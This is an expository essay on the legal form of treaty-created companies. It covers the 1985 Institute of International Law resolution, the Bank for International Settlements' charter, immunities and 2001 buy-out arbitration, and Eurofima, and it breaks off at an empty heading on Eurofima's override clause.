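# Companies created by treaty: their legal form and what it would mean for an AI developer

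## What a company created by treaty is

A treaty company is one that states create by treaty, or whose articles of association or legal privileges they fix by treaty. It has shares, a board, customers and annual accounts like other companies, but most or all of its shares belong to public bodies from several countries, such as governments, central banks or state railways. For example, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which dates from 1930, is a bank for central banks. Eurofima, also in Basel, raises money to buy railway rolling stock. The International Moselle Company financed the works that opened the river Moselle to large barges, and Eurochemic ran a plant in Belgium that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel.

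The same legal questions come up for every company created by treaty. Does it exist under one country's law, under international law or under both? Can anyone sue it or seize its property? How far does the company law of the host state, where it has its registered seat, apply to it? Does it pay tax? States that wanted to build advanced AI through a jointly owned company would have to settle these points in its founding documents.

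### Why states choose a company

States that want to act together usually set up an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations, which is funded by its members' contributions. Few of these organisations trade. Judge wrote *Multinational Business Enterprises* for the Union of International Associations, which publishes a yearbook of international bodies. It described nearly all intergovernmental organisations as non-profit and named Eurochemic and Eurofima among the few exceptions.

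The Austrian jurist Ignaz Seidl-Hohenveldern explained why states make the exception in his reports in the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Vol. 60, Part I* (1983). He began with the distinction lawyers draw between a state acting with sovereign authority (*jure imperii*), as when it polices air traffic or rations fuel, and a state acting as a manager (*jure gestionis*), as when it runs a power station or sells coal. When several states share a public aim that calls only for management, such as a dam on a border river, they can pool their money in an enterprise that follows ordinary law except where the aim requires otherwise.

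The ordinary features of a company are useful for this. Share capital lets the partners contribute in fixed proportions. It also lets regions, towns and state-owned firms take a stake, although most constitutions bar them from making treaties or narrowly limit their power to do so. Customers and suppliers need detailed rules on contracts and debts. The charter of an ordinary international organisation has only a line or two on its legal capacity, such as Article 104 of the UN Charter, which would not be enough for a trading body. Lenders may offer better terms when they know which law applies and which court will hear them, and Seidl-Hohenveldern thought that immunity from lawsuits would make credit harder to get. A profit-and-loss account lets the owners see how much their public aim is costing them.

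An enterprise with such an account can still be an unsound business. These companies do not exist to maximize profit, and Seidl-Hohenveldern complained that founding states gave little thought to whether the companies could survive. One of his examples was the International Institute for the Management of Technology, a school in Milan that had to compete with Harvard Business School and the established school at Fontainebleau. Its owners eventually paid to wind it up.

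A purely national company would be simpler still. States avoid one when they fear the host state would gain too much influence over the common enterprise through its legislature and courts. Seidl-Hohenveldern thought this reluctance grows with the public interest at stake. He expected partners to see no harm in placing a shared municipal rubbish tip under local law, but to hesitate over a large nuclear enterprise.

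### The basic terms

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Under national law, it lets a company own land, sign contracts and go to court. A regional investment bank that wants to sell bonds in a country outside its founding treaty therefore needs personality under that country's law. Under international law, it lets a body hold rights and duties in its dealings with states. In 1948 the Bank for International Settlements exchanged letters with the British, French and American governments about the return of gold that Germany had looted, and the exchange appears in the United Nations treaty series. The legal scholar Libbrecht took this as proof that the Bank can hold rights under international law. Seidl-Hohenveldern, who cited the episode in his report to the Institute of International Law, thought that most jointly owned enterprises need only national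 personality, because they exercise no sovereign power.

If a company has immunity from suit, nobody can sue it in a national court without its consent, not even a bank whose loan it has failed to repay. Immunity from seizure protects a company's property from attachment, requisition, confiscation or expropriation, so even a creditor who had won in court could not take its locomotives. States can grant one of these immunities without the other.

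A tax privilege exempts a company from tax that an ordinary company would owe, or reduces that tax. The 1949 convention between France and Switzerland on Basel-Mulhouse airport had no special rule on corporate tax, and Seidl-Hohenveldern takes this to mean that the airport company's profits fell under the French tax on company profits.

The statutes are the company's articles of association, which states often annex to the treaty. Eurochemic's statutes, for example, let its board adopt management rules. Residual law is the national law, usually the host state's company law, that fills gaps in the treaty and the statutes. Eurochemic's statutes had only two sketchy articles on winding up the company, so Belgian law had to supply the rest.

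### The Helsinki resolution of 1985

The Institute of International Law is a learned society of international lawyers. Its resolutions do not bind states, but courts and treaty drafters can use them as expert opinion. On 28 August 1985, in Helsinki, the Institute adopted *The Law Applicable to Joint International State or Quasi-State Enterprises*, the nearest thing to a general statement of the law on jointly owned state companies. Seidl-Hohenveldern prepared the drafts as rapporteur.

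Under Article 1 a joint international enterprise combines three features:

- two or more states, subdivisions of states or other state-controlled entities have a dominant participation in its capital;
- its aims are of general economic interest, and it pursues them, in one country or several, principally through private-law procedures;
- it is distinct from the bodies that own it.

The drafters had some trouble wording the reference to private-law procedures. Seidl-Hohenveldern's drafts for the Institute of International Law had used the Latin test, *jure gestionis*. Suzanne Bastid, a member of the drafting commission, objected that quasi-commercial management was the wrong test for a scientific enterprise or the construction of a public work. Seidl-Hohenveldern himself admitted that the line was hard to draw. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, charges for its services, but one could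 equally see it as an international police authority for the skies. The final text omits the Latin term, and its word "principally" leaves room for a company that occasionally exercises public power, for example by rationing its product in a shortage.

Article 1 does not require a treaty. Two towns on either side of a border that set up a joint waterworks by contract could meet all three conditions. Treaty companies are one kind within this wider class, and scholars have used several names for all or part of it. *Corporations in and under International Law* (Seidl-Hohenveldern, 1987) uses "common inter-State enterprises". The jurist Adam used *établissements publics internationaux*, after the French public-law body that runs a public service with its own legal personality. Wolfgang Friedmann, who compared state-owned corporations across legal systems, used "international public corporation".

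These terms do not all cover the same companies. Adam and Sundström both looked for an international entity that grants rights to private persons, and Sundström wrote of "public international utility corporations". Libbrecht asked whether the enterprise supplied services to private persons. Berthold Goldman's term "international companies" also covered private multinationals. Seidl-Hohenveldern rejected the term *établissement public* because some legal systems lack the form and those that have it define it in different ways.

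Article 2 of the resolution allows three ways of founding an enterprise, alone or in combination. The participants can conclude a treaty, as the founders of the BIS did in January 1930 and those of Eurochemic did in December 1957. An international organisation can found the enterprise by decision, as happened with the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, under the treaty that set up the European Atomic Energy Community. Or the participants can contract with one another under national law, general principles of law, international law or a mixture of these. Paul Reuter, another member of the commission, had objected to listing decisions of organisations separately because, he argued, they always rest on an agreement between the partner states. The 1982 draft accordingly did not list them separately, but the Institute restored them in 1985.

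Under Article 4, the founders may also choose the legal form. They may adopt a model from national law, such as a defined type of company, as the Moselle states did when they chose a German limited company. Or they may set the purpose and rules themselves and use national law only in certain respects or not at all. The states behind the Milan school referred to no national law, even for filling gaps. The founders of the Joint European Torus expressly stated that it is not a company under the British Companies Acts, although it has its seat in England.

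#### Why a treaty does not settle the governing law

According to Article 4(2), the use of a treaty to found a company "does not necessarily imply that the enterprise shall be governed by public international law".

States often need a treaty for reasons that have little to do with the company. In 1956 France and West Germany settled the status of the Saar, a coal region on their border. They needed a treaty because the settlement covered sovereign matters such as the region's currency. The sale of Saar coal was also in dispute, so they used the same treaty to found Saarlor, a company to handle the sales. Seidl-Hohenveldern told the Institute of International Law that the clauses on Saarlor were still contractual in nature, regardless of which document contained them.

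Under Article 5(2), the founding documents of any joint enterprise may depart from the national law that the founders have chosen, either expressly or by implication where a national rule is incompatible with the documents' object and purpose. But only a treaty can displace mandatory rules, which the founders of an ordinary company cannot contract out of. A group of towns or state railways acting by contract remains bound by them.

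This makes a practical difference when the treaty ends. The Saar provisions on Saarlor ran for 25 years, until 1981. Seidl-Hohenveldern reasoned that their expiry would not have affected the company if they had merely set it up under the law of one state. But they had changed French and German company law for Saarlor's benefit, so he thought its existence depended on them and that only a new treaty could properly prolong it. The owners continued the company without one. Seidl-Hohenveldern later wrote only that this decision may have exceeded the company's powers, and he reported the opposite view of Rolshoven and Jehne, who believed that the statutes allowed Saarlor's own organs to extend its life if both governments approved. The question seems to have remained open, so founders have good reason to write down what happens to the company when the treaty expires.

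#### Which rules come first

Articles 5 and 6 in effect rank the sources of law that govern relations among the owners. The treaty and the statutes come first, and anyone interpreting the statutes must do so in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The national law that the founders chose comes next. If they chose it as the main law, it applies wherever the founding documents do not depart from it. If they chose it only as residual law, a court may turn to it only after trying to settle the question by interpreting the documents. Where neither the documents nor a chosen law governs the question, the general principles common to the legal systems of the states concerned apply, together with the general principles of the law of international organisations and, where appropriate, other international law. The 1982 draft instead placed the law of whichever court was hearing the case last.

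Basel-Mulhouse airport shows how this order can affect tax. The 1949 convention defines "profit" for sharing out profits, and French tax law defines it differently. If a court reads the convention's definition broadly enough to cover tax, that definition applies, but if the court confines it to profit-sharing, there is a gap and French law fills it. Seidl-Hohenveldern preferred the broad reading, and Article 6(2) also supports it, since a court must exhaust the founding documents before turning to residual law. A host state's tax office might well disagree.

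Article 5(4) lets the founders choose to have national law apply to the company as it stood when they adopted the founding documents. Seidl-Hohenveldern argued in his report to the Institute of International Law that later changes apply if the founders say nothing, and gave nuclear safety rules as an obvious case in which they should. The law of a parent organisation, by contrast, applies only where the founders expressly provide for it. For example, Eurochemic had the same working languages, English and French, as the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which had proposed its creation. If that organisation or its successor, the OECD, had added Spanish, Eurochemic could have ignored the change.

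Article 8 deals with questions that the other articles leave open. The courts of many countries decide questions about a foreign company's existence or internal affairs under its "personal law", normally the law of the country it belongs to. For a joint enterprise, the personal law is whichever law the founding documents determine, expressly or by implication. Seidl-Hohenveldern had gone further, arguing that where the partners had excluded national law or reduced it to a residual role, the founding agreement itself should count as the company's national law.

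### What the Institute left out

In the preamble, the Institute of International Law excluded five subjects: the enterprise's relations with its employees, its nationality, diplomatic protection (a state's right to take up a company's claim against another state), privileges and immunities, and the participants' responsibility for what the enterprise does or fails to do. Seidl-Hohenveldern's 1980 draft had proposed rules on all of these except employee relations. He recorded with some regret in the Institute's papers that the drafting commission dropped them because the members did not think they could all be debated and approved in one session.

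These omissions are serious for anyone who deals with such a company from outside. An employee needs to know which labour law applies. Nationality can decide what happens to the company's assets in a war. During the Second World War, the United States extended its licensing controls on Swiss assets to the assets of the BIS. A lender needs to know whether it can sue the company at all. According to the 1980 draft, no customary rule of international law gives these enterprises immunity, so their founders must write it into a treaty, and the treaty binds only the states that are party to it. The draft made an exception for sovereign tasks that states delegate to an enterprise, because any state's sovereign acts already have immunity in foreign courts.

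Member liability, the duty of the owner states to pay the company's debts, was more contentious. The preamble of the commission's 1982 draft referred to the subsidiary responsibility that the partner states "bear". The Institut de Droit international's *Le droit applicable aux entreprises internationales communes, étatiques ou paraétatiques* (1985), the authoritative French text of the adopted resolution, describes that responsibility as only *éventuelle* (possible). Seidl-Hohenveldern himself favoured proportional shares in 1980 and joint liability for the whole in 1987. Founders who say nothing about debts or immunities therefore cannot count on the resolution to fill the gap.

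### From national company to international organisation

Treaty companies differ mainly in how far their founders have moved them away from ordinary company law. The main cases fall at three points on that scale.

| Point on the scale | Role of national company law | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| National company under treaty supervision | Governs the company, as it would any other of its type | International Moselle Company |
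| Treaty company with residual national law | Fills the gaps in the treaty and the statutes | Eurofima, Eurochemic |
| Company recognised as an international organisation | Yields to the company's international status | Bank for International Settlements |

At the national end, the states agree by treaty which company to form and how to supervise it, and company law governs most other matters. Seidl-Hohenveldern accepted that the owners of the Moselle company could dissolve it under German company law without amending the treaty article that provides for it. In the middle, the host state's law is overridden more often. Eurofima's founders included a clause that explicitly keeps its statutes valid even where they conflict with Swiss law. The BIS is at the international end. It has share capital, but Giovanoli describes it in *The Role of the Bank for International Settlements in International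 Monetary Cooperation* as the oldest international organisation in its field.

Writers sometimes classify the same company differently. *Die Erweiterung des Kreises der Völkerrechtssubjekte* (1962), a German article on the widening circle of bodies with rights and duties under international law, uses Eurofima as its example of an organisation under the national law of a member state, in contrast to the United Nations. Judge listed Eurofima as an intergovernmental organisation. The two descriptions are compatible because Judge was compiling a directory of bodies that governments had set up, whereas the German article sorted organisations by the legal order in which they operate.

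## The Bank for International Settlements: a company limited by shares and an international organisation

The Bank for International Settlements is a company limited by shares under Article 1 of its statutes, and its host state, Switzerland, treats it as an international organisation. Both descriptions stem from how seven governments founded the Bank in 1930. The Bank forced out its private shareholders in 2001, and the arbitration that followed tested whether it could be both.

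### The founding in 1930

The idea of a permanent body for cooperation between central banks is older than the First World War. According to Giovanoli, who was the Bank's legal adviser, governments acted on it only when they needed an institution to channel German reparation payments under a new schedule, the Young Plan. On 20 January 1930, at a conference in The Hague, Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan signed a convention with Switzerland. The convention has only three articles, which the Bank reprints in French in *Textes fondamentaux* (2019), a collection of its founding documents.

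It took four legal acts to create the Bank:

1. In Article 1 of the convention, Switzerland promised to grant the Bank a charter without delay and to give it the force of law.
2. The Swiss Parliament approved the convention and the Swiss government ratified it. This also granted the charter, whose text formed part of the convention.
3. Paragraph 1 of the charter incorporated the Bank, and paragraph 2 approved the statutes annexed to it.
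4. The founding shareholders signed an instrument of foundation in Rome on 27 February 1930. They were the central banks of the other six countries and an American banking group that included J. P. Morgan & Company, which took part because the US monetary authorities did not.

The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) set the Bank's authorised capital at 500 million Swiss francs, divided into 200,000 shares. The Bank opened on 17 May 1930. Switzerland had by then bound itself to the convention for only 15 years, because extending it to the whole life of the Bank required the assent of the Swiss people. The extension followed on 10 June.

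Since then Switzerland has been unable to repeal or amend the charter without the other signatories' agreement. Governments cannot easily close the Bank from outside either. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the International Monetary Fund, recommended liquidating the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". The recommendation was not binding, as Giovanoli points out, and no government acted on it. Under the present statutes only the Bank's general meeting can wind it up, by a three-quarters majority.

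The founders had two reasons for choosing a company. The first was that most of the founding central banks were themselves limited companies at the time, although they worked under state control. The second, to which Giovanoli gives more weight, was to keep the Bank's organisation and finances as free as possible from direct government influence. Share capital also limited the owners' losses, because under Article 11 of the statutes shareholders are liable for the Bank's commitments only up to the nominal value of their shares.

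### Why the treaty did not create the Bank directly

The governments had Switzerland incorporate the Bank rather than creating it directly by treaty. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2002), issued by the arbitrators who heard the shareholders' case seventy years later, explains why. (The Court, in The Hague, provides the registry for such cases.) Some of the governments apparently doubted whether a treaty could establish a company limited by shares under international law, and whether other countries would recognise such a company. A Swiss charter removed the doubt, because everyone accepted that a state could create companies.

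This indirect route took little extra work, because Switzerland treats international law as automatically part of its legal order. The Swiss government granted the charter by ratifying the convention, without a separate act of Parliament. In a country such as the United Kingdom, where a treaty does not change domestic law by itself, the same plan would have needed legislation.

The detour left the Bank's status unclear. In its message to Parliament of 7 February 1930, the Swiss government described the charter as an act of domestic law that gave the Bank legal personality under Swiss law. None of the 1930 texts mentions international personality. Lawyers disagreed for decades about what the Bank was, and Giovanoli sorts them into three camps. Some, mostly in the early years, saw a Swiss limited company with a few special rights. Others saw a body so unusual that it fitted no known category.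 The third view, which prevailed, was that the BIS is an international organisation like any other, except that its members are central banks. Giovanoli thought this hard to dispute after 1987, when Switzerland expressly acknowledged the Bank's international legal personality. He worked for the BIS when he wrote this, but the arbitrators later reached the same conclusion.

### What the charter gives the Bank

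Paragraph 4 of the charter protects twelve of the 58 articles of the statutes. They cover, among other things, the Bank's seat, objects and capital, voting rights, the composition of the board, the distribution of profits and the settlement of disputes. One of them, Article 24, forbids the Bank to issue banknotes, lend to governments or acquire a controlling interest in a business. To change a protected article, the Bank needs a two-thirds majority of its board, a majority of the general meeting and a Swiss law supplementing the charter. Switzerland has promised in the convention not to approve such a change without the other governments' agreement.

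The Swiss government also wanted this restriction, and told Parliament in 1930 that it had signed on condition that nobody could alter the Bank's character without Swiss consent. Amendments in 1969, 1975 and 2016 went through the full procedure. The Swiss government's approval has been enough to meet paragraph 4's requirement for a "law".

Under paragraph 5, the statutes are valid despite any inconsistency with "any present or future Swiss law", and so are later amendments that the Bank has made by the correct procedure. The Bank's board and general meeting can therefore amend the 46 unprotected articles without asking Switzerland, and the new text still prevails over Swiss legislation, provided it does not conflict with a protected article. As Giovanoli notes, the powers of the Bank's board differ considerably from those under ordinary company law, and the Swiss banking legislation introduced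 in 1934 does not apply to the Bank. The arbitrators accepted that Swiss law could still govern formalities, such as the procedure at general meetings, where it does not conflict with the treaty documents.

Four paragraphs deal with tax. Paragraph 6 lists the taxes from which the Bank is exempt:

- duties on documents for its formation or liquidation, and on the first issue of its shares;
- all taxes on its capital, reserves and profits, whether or not it distributes them;
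- taxes on loans that it issued to raise money against future German payments;
- taxes on the salaries of staff and directors who are not Swiss.

Switzerland remained free to tax other people living there, including shareholders who received dividends. Paragraph 7 exempts government deposits under the Young Plan. Paragraph 8 extends all these exemptions to future taxes under any name, and to cantonal and municipal taxes as well as federal ones. Since paragraph 6 is a closed list, a tax authority might still look for a tax it does not cover. Paragraph 9 therefore allows only general taxes that other banks in Basel or elsewhere in Switzerland also pay, in law and in fact, so the canton of Basel could not, for instance, impose a levy on the BIS alone.

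Paragraph 10 protects the Bank's property, and everything others deposit with it, from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation and limits on moving gold or currency, "in time of peace and in time of war". This was perhaps the most valuable clause in the charter, because the Bank was to hold the reserves of countries that had recently fought each other. The terms were public before the conference. The Evening Post's *International Bank* (1929), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, listed this immunity and the tax exemption on 16 November 1929.

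Under paragraph 11, disputes between Switzerland and the Bank over the meaning of the charter go to a five-member international tribunal, so Swiss courts do not make the final decision on what Switzerland has promised. The governments had set up the tribunal in their main reparations agreement. Switzerland may add a member of its own for such a case, and the president then has a casting vote.

### Immunity from seizure and immunity from suit

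In a protocol signed in Brussels on 30 July 1936, sixteen governments declared that paragraph 10 expressed their intention only imperfectly, and they clarified it in two ways. The immunity covers cash, bullion, securities and anything else that banks normally accept for deposit. It also covers property that another institution holds on the Bank's instructions, in its name and for its account. Gold that a central bank entrusts to the BIS therefore has the same protection in a London vault as in Basel, because the United Kingdom signed the protocol. The United States was not among the sixteen.

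Neither the charter nor the protocol grants immunity from suit. Both protect property from official measures, and neither mentions lawsuits. The Bank's immunity in the Swiss courts now rests on a headquarters agreement that it concluded with the Swiss government on 10 February 1987, and on a similar clause in Article 55 of its statutes. Under Article 4 of the agreement, as the BIS reprints it, nobody can sue the Bank in Switzerland except in three situations:

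- the Bank has expressly waived its immunity in the particular case;
- a contractual partner brings a civil or commercial claim arising from a banking or financial transaction, and the parties have not agreed on arbitration;
- someone claims damages for harm that one of the Bank's vehicles has caused.

Staff must take employment disputes to the Bank's own Administrative Tribunal rather than to Swiss courts. The Tribunal works under rules made by the board, and its decisions are final.

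The exception for financial transactions matters most. A commercial bank that trades currency with the BIS can sue over the trade and enforce a final judgment against the Bank's assets. Seidl-Hohenveldern raised the concern that immunity from lawsuits makes it harder for jointly owned enterprises to get credit. The exception largely meets this concern, because the BIS keeps its immunity only where its trading partners have no stake.

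Under Article 4(4) of the agreement, nobody may attach deposits at the Bank, claims against it or shares in it, wherever they are and whoever holds them, unless the Bank has expressly agreed beforehand. If a government defaults on its bonds while its central bank keeps part of the country's reserves at the Bank, a bondholder who has won a judgment against the government cannot reach that deposit through the Swiss courts. The article makes an exception for final judgments in claims against the Bank itself, but not for judgments against its depositors.

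The agreement also widened the tax exemptions, replacing the closed list of 1930 with a general exemption from direct taxes. For real estate, this exemption covers only buildings that the Bank owns and occupies. Swiss staff became exempt from income tax on their salaries too, provided the Bank taxes them internally. The Bank still pays charges for particular services.

### The forced buy-out of 2001

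The Bank had private shareholders from its founding in 1930 until it removed them in 2001. Some central banks could not hold shares or found them too expensive, so the statutes allowed subscribers to sell their shares to the public. Private investors bought all or part of the American, French and Belgian issues, and the shares traded in Paris and Zurich. Private shareholders received dividends but could not vote. The central bank of each country, or its nominee, cast the votes for all the shares subscribed there.

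The Bank had long wanted to remove these investors, but its voluntary offers in 1936 and 1975 had little success. On 11 September 2000 the board proposed to restrict ownership to central banks, and an extraordinary general meeting amended the statutes on 8 January 2001. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration award, private investors then held 72,648 of the 529,165 shares, or 13.73 per cent. (The BIS's *Note to former private shareholders* (2002) gives 72,638.) The Bank paid 16,000 Swiss francs a share on the recommendation of J. P. Morgan. The board calculated that this was 95 per cent above the market price for the American shares and 155 per cent above it for the French ones.

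Three sets of former shareholders brought claims. Horst Reineccius, a German who represented himself, had owned 20 shares. First Eagle, an American group of mutual funds, had owned about 9,100. Pierre Mathieu, a Frenchman, had owned eight, and a horse-show society that had owned one share joined him. Article 54 of the statutes sends disputes between the Bank and its shareholders to the same tribunal that hears its disputes with Switzerland. The tribunal's membership rules still reflect the circumstances of 1930. The chair must be an American, and two members must come from countries that were neutral in the First World War, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Arbitral Tribunal*.

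#### Whether the Bank is an international organisation

Only First Eagle questioned the status of the BIS. It argued that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have no private shareholders, that the BIS does the same business as commercial banks, and that the BIS makes large profits. The BIS relied on its host-country agreements with Switzerland (1987), China (1998) and Mexico, but First Eagle denied that these recognised the BIS as an international organisation.

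The tribunal sided with the Bank, calling it a "sui generis creation which is an international organization" (*sui generis* means in a class of its own). Governments had created it by treaty, and Switzerland had agreed not to subject it to Swiss law. Its tasks, first German reparations and then cooperation between central banks, had been public and international from the start. The host countries had also recognised it.

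The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal's reasoning on profit is persuasive. Any international organisation may have to do some business to carry out its public tasks, and First Eagle itself admitted that making a profit differs from trying to maximise it. The tribunal cited the Swiss government's message of 1930, in which the government expected the Bank to earn considerable sums but did not regard profit as its main purpose. The purpose the profits had to serve was decisive. The Bank's conduct is consistent with this, since it had paid out only a small part of its profits and put the rest into reserves, which annoyed its private investors.

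The award is less useful on private ownership. The tribunal replied that First Eagle was assuming the point it had to prove, and then relied on the treaty and the Bank's functions. A treaty cannot be enough on its own, because states have also used treaties to found companies under ordinary national law. The tribunal gave a better answer later in the award, when it rejected a complaint of discrimination on the ground that private shareholders had never had any part in governing the Bank. Investors with a seventh of the capital and no votes could hardly make it a private company. The award is little help on the harder question of whether a treaty company would keep its international status if private shareholders could elect directors.

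#### Which law applied

Only Mathieu argued that the buy-out was illegal. He claimed that the statutes allowed the Bank to amend articles but not to add new ones, as it had done with Article 18A on the compulsory purchase. At the very least, he argued, the Bank should have used the stricter procedure that requires a Swiss law. He also relied on an internal memorandum of 1936, which warned that the general meeting could not "deprive shareholders of their membership in the common venture". If these arguments failed, he maintained that the purchase was still an unlawful expropriation.

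The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal decided the point by looking first to the convention, charter and statutes, as special rules agreed for this body. It would turn to general international law only if those documents had no answer or violated a fundamental principle. It did not apply Swiss or Dutch public policy, which Mathieu had also invoked. This order of sources is much the same as the one the Institute of International Law adopted in 1985 for jointly owned companies, except that the Institute's has national law in the middle.

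Mathieu lost on this basis. An amendment can add an article, as the Bank had done in 1969, and Article 18A did not change any of the protected articles. The Bank had told Switzerland about the plan, and Switzerland had not objected. The buy-out also served a public purpose. In a memorandum of November 1998, the Bank's secretariat had complained that private shareholders restricted the Bank's policy on profits and had hurt its negotiations with other countries over immunities and tax. The Bank had signed its agreement with China for an office in Hong Kong six months before the memorandum.

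The Bank won only part of its case. It had argued that it was exercising sovereign power when it cancelled the shares, much as a state does when it legislates for its citizens, and that human rights law therefore required only "appropriate" compensation. The tribunal rejected the comparison because an organisation does not acquire sovereign powers merely by being international.

#### The price

The parties disagreed most over how much the Bank should pay for the shares. The Bank argued that the market price was the right measure and that it had paid about twice that. The claimants replied that the market price was low because the Bank kept most of its profits, and that each share was worth a proportionate part of the Bank's net assets. J. P. Morgan had also calculated that figure, but had then taken off 45 per cent because the shares had no votes and were hard to sell.

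The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal valued the private shareholders' shares at net asset value less 30 per cent. Under general international law it would have accepted the market price, but the Bank's statutes took precedence, and they give all shares equal rights in any distribution of assets. The statutes had no rule for a compulsory purchase, so the tribunal examined how the Bank itself had valued its shares. When the board set a price for new shares in 1969, it rejected the market price as unreliable and used net asset value less 30 per cent instead. Central banks that joined later paid on the same basis.

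In the second phase, most of the parties agreed on net assets of 33,936 francs a share, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2003). That figure excluded the Bank's buildings and their contents, which an appraiser valued at 168,094,000 francs, or about 318 francs a share. Adding them brought the total to 34,253.66 francs a share. After the 30 per cent discount, each share was worth 23,977.56 francs. The Bank had already paid 16,000 francs a share, so the tribunal ordered it to pay the remaining 7,977.56, with simple interest at 5 per cent from 8 January 2001.

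The final price was therefore almost 50% more than the Bank had offered, and nearly three times the market price of the American shares. The Bank had committed to paying all former private shareholders whatever the tribunal awarded, so the ruling could cost it around 580 million francs before interest. Somewhat surprisingly, the special law of a treaty company gave its private investors more than general international law would have, because the Bank had to follow its own statutes and past practice.

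Before going to arbitration, First Eagle had sued the Bank in the United States, in breach of Article 54. The tribunal ordered First Eagle to reimburse $587,413.49 that the Bank had spent defending that suit.

### A new agreement for each new office

The charter binds Switzerland, and the 1936 protocol binds the states that have joined it. When the BIS opens an office elsewhere, it has to negotiate its legal position there. The BIS lists the following arrangements on its website. All but the first two are for centres of its Innovation Hub, which works with central banks on financial technology.

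| Office | Legal basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Agreement with China | May 1998 |
| Mexico City | Agreement with Mexico | November 2001 |
| Singapore | Order under Singapore's law on international organisations | 2020 |
| Stockholm | Agreement with Sweden | February 2021 |
| London | Agreement with the United Kingdom | April 2021 |
| Paris | Agreement with France | September 2021 |
| Frankfurt | Agreement with Germany | December 2022 |
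| Toronto | Agreement with Canada | January 2024 |

The United Kingdom, France and Germany were among the founders of the Bank in 1930, and Canada signed the protocol in 1936. They still needed new agreements because in the older treaties they had promised not to interfere with the Bank's property, but had not exempted the Bank from lawsuits or general taxation, or settled the position of its staff.

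The British agreement entered into force on the day the second party signed it, but the French one took sixteen months to do so. Sweden's government put its agreement before parliament, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's official text, *Värdlandsavtal mellan Sveriges regering och Banken för internationell betalningsutjämning* (2021).

Under the BIS's *Host Country Agreement* with the United Kingdom, the Bank has immunity from suit only within its official activities. The agreement keeps the Swiss exceptions for waiver and financial transactions, and adds exceptions for death or personal injury caused in the UK, the enforcement of arbitration awards, and counterclaims in cases the Bank has brought. The Bank needs no banking licence and pays no direct tax on its official activities, but it must comply with British sanctions. The government may also apply national security safeguards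 after contacting the Bank to work out suitable measures.

Article 6 of the British text allows someone injured by the Bank to sue, but it lifts the immunity from seizure only for judgments on financial transactions and for arbitration awards. On this wording, a person who won damages for an injury could not enforce the judgment against the Bank's property unless the Bank agreed. The Bank promises to do its best to settle disputes where it has not waived immunity, but this is weaker protection than a right to enforce.

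Canada gave effect to its agreement with the Bank through domestic law. It signed the agreement on 31 January 2024 (Government of Canada, 2024), and the cabinet made the *Bank for International Settlements Privileges and Immunities Order* (Government of Canada, 2024) on 19 April, six days before the agreement entered into force. Under the order, the Bank has the legal capacities of a corporation in Canada while it carries out its official activities. The order also grants the Bank privileges set out in the convention that protects the United Nations, but only to the extent that the agreement specifies. Canadian citizens and permanent residents who work for the Bank remain liable to Canadian tax.

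### India's tax exemption of 2026

A country can also give the Bank a single privilege without hosting an office or signing a full agreement. In June 2026 India gave it a tax exemption by ordinance, a form of temporary legislation. The exemption covers only interest that the Bank earns on Indian government securities and capital gains when it sells or redeems them, according to questions and answers that TaxTMI, an Indian tax information service, published on 5 June. The securities must be held through a specified investment pool in rupees, which the Bank would manage for central banks and other monetary authorities.

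The government of India, then under British rule, signed the Brussels protocol in 1936, but the protocol deals with seizure and similar measures and has no clause on income tax. India's tax law already had comparable exemptions for the European Investment Bank and the Nordic Investment Bank, both limited to interest on specified loans. The ordinance put the BIS's tax treatment in place before the bank had invested in India.

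## Eurofima: a railway finance company whose statutes override Swiss law

Eurofima is a joint-stock company in Basel that borrows money from investors to finance trains. Railways own it, and 25 European states have joined its founding convention. Its statutes take precedence over Swiss law, as those of the BIS do, but its founders gave it far fewer privileges than the BIS has, and no immunity from lawsuits. They promised that it would not add to the railways' tax bills, exempted it from a short list of Swiss taxes and gave state backing to the railways' debts to it.

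### What the company does and why it needed a treaty

Eurofima sells bonds and lends the money to the railways that own it, according to EUROFIMA's *Proposed Amendments to Statutes* (2025), a notice to investors. This gives the railways an alternative to borrowing in their own name to pay for new trains. In 2025, for example, Eurofima issued a €400 million bond that matures in May 2040. Most of the money it raised that year went into electric trains and passenger coaches.

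Under the statutes of 1955, which appear in English with the convention in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1960), the company was originally meant to order standardised rolling stock itself and then rent or sell it to the railways. Fourteen railways took shares worth 50 million Swiss francs. Only 12.7 million of this was cash, and the German, French, Italian, Belgian and Dutch railways supplied the other 37.3 million as wagons.

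The German and French railways originally held 26 per cent of the capital each. Shareholders voted in the general assembly in proportion to their capital, but major decisions such as amending the statutes or dissolving the company needed the support of 70 per cent of the capital. Each railway with at least 2 per cent could propose two directors, and every director had one vote on the board. The German and French railways could therefore fill four of the original twenty seats, although together they held more than half the capital.

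The railways could have formed Eurofima under Swiss law alone, and the preamble to the convention records that they had already agreed to establish it. But they also needed promises that only governments could make. A company that bought trains and resold them might pay tax that a direct purchase would have avoided. Trains had to cross customs borders, and in 1955 governments still controlled the movement of money between countries. According to the preamble, Eurofima could keep borrowing only if the railways met their obligations to it "in all circumstances".

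Some of these promises came with reservations. Switzerland declared that it would let money borrowed abroad into the country only as far as Eurofima needed it to meet its obligations. The Netherlands replied that it did not consider itself bound by this reading.

Fourteen governments signed the convention in Bern on 20 October 1955. It could not fully enter into force until Switzerland had ratified it and the ratifying states' railways held at least 80 per cent of the capital. On the original distribution of shares, French ratification in April 1959 brought the total to about 75 per cent, and Italy's on 22 June raised it above 80 per cent. The convention entered into force a month later.

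The company opened long before that, because Article 16 let governments apply the convention provisionally as far as their constitutions allowed. The Dutch Treaty Database dates provisional application from 30 March 1956, the day Switzerland ratified. But Belgium, France, Italy and Luxembourg had excluded the main tax clauses from this. So for about three years, Eurofima had no binding promise on tax from the home governments of two of its three largest shareholders.

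### The override clause

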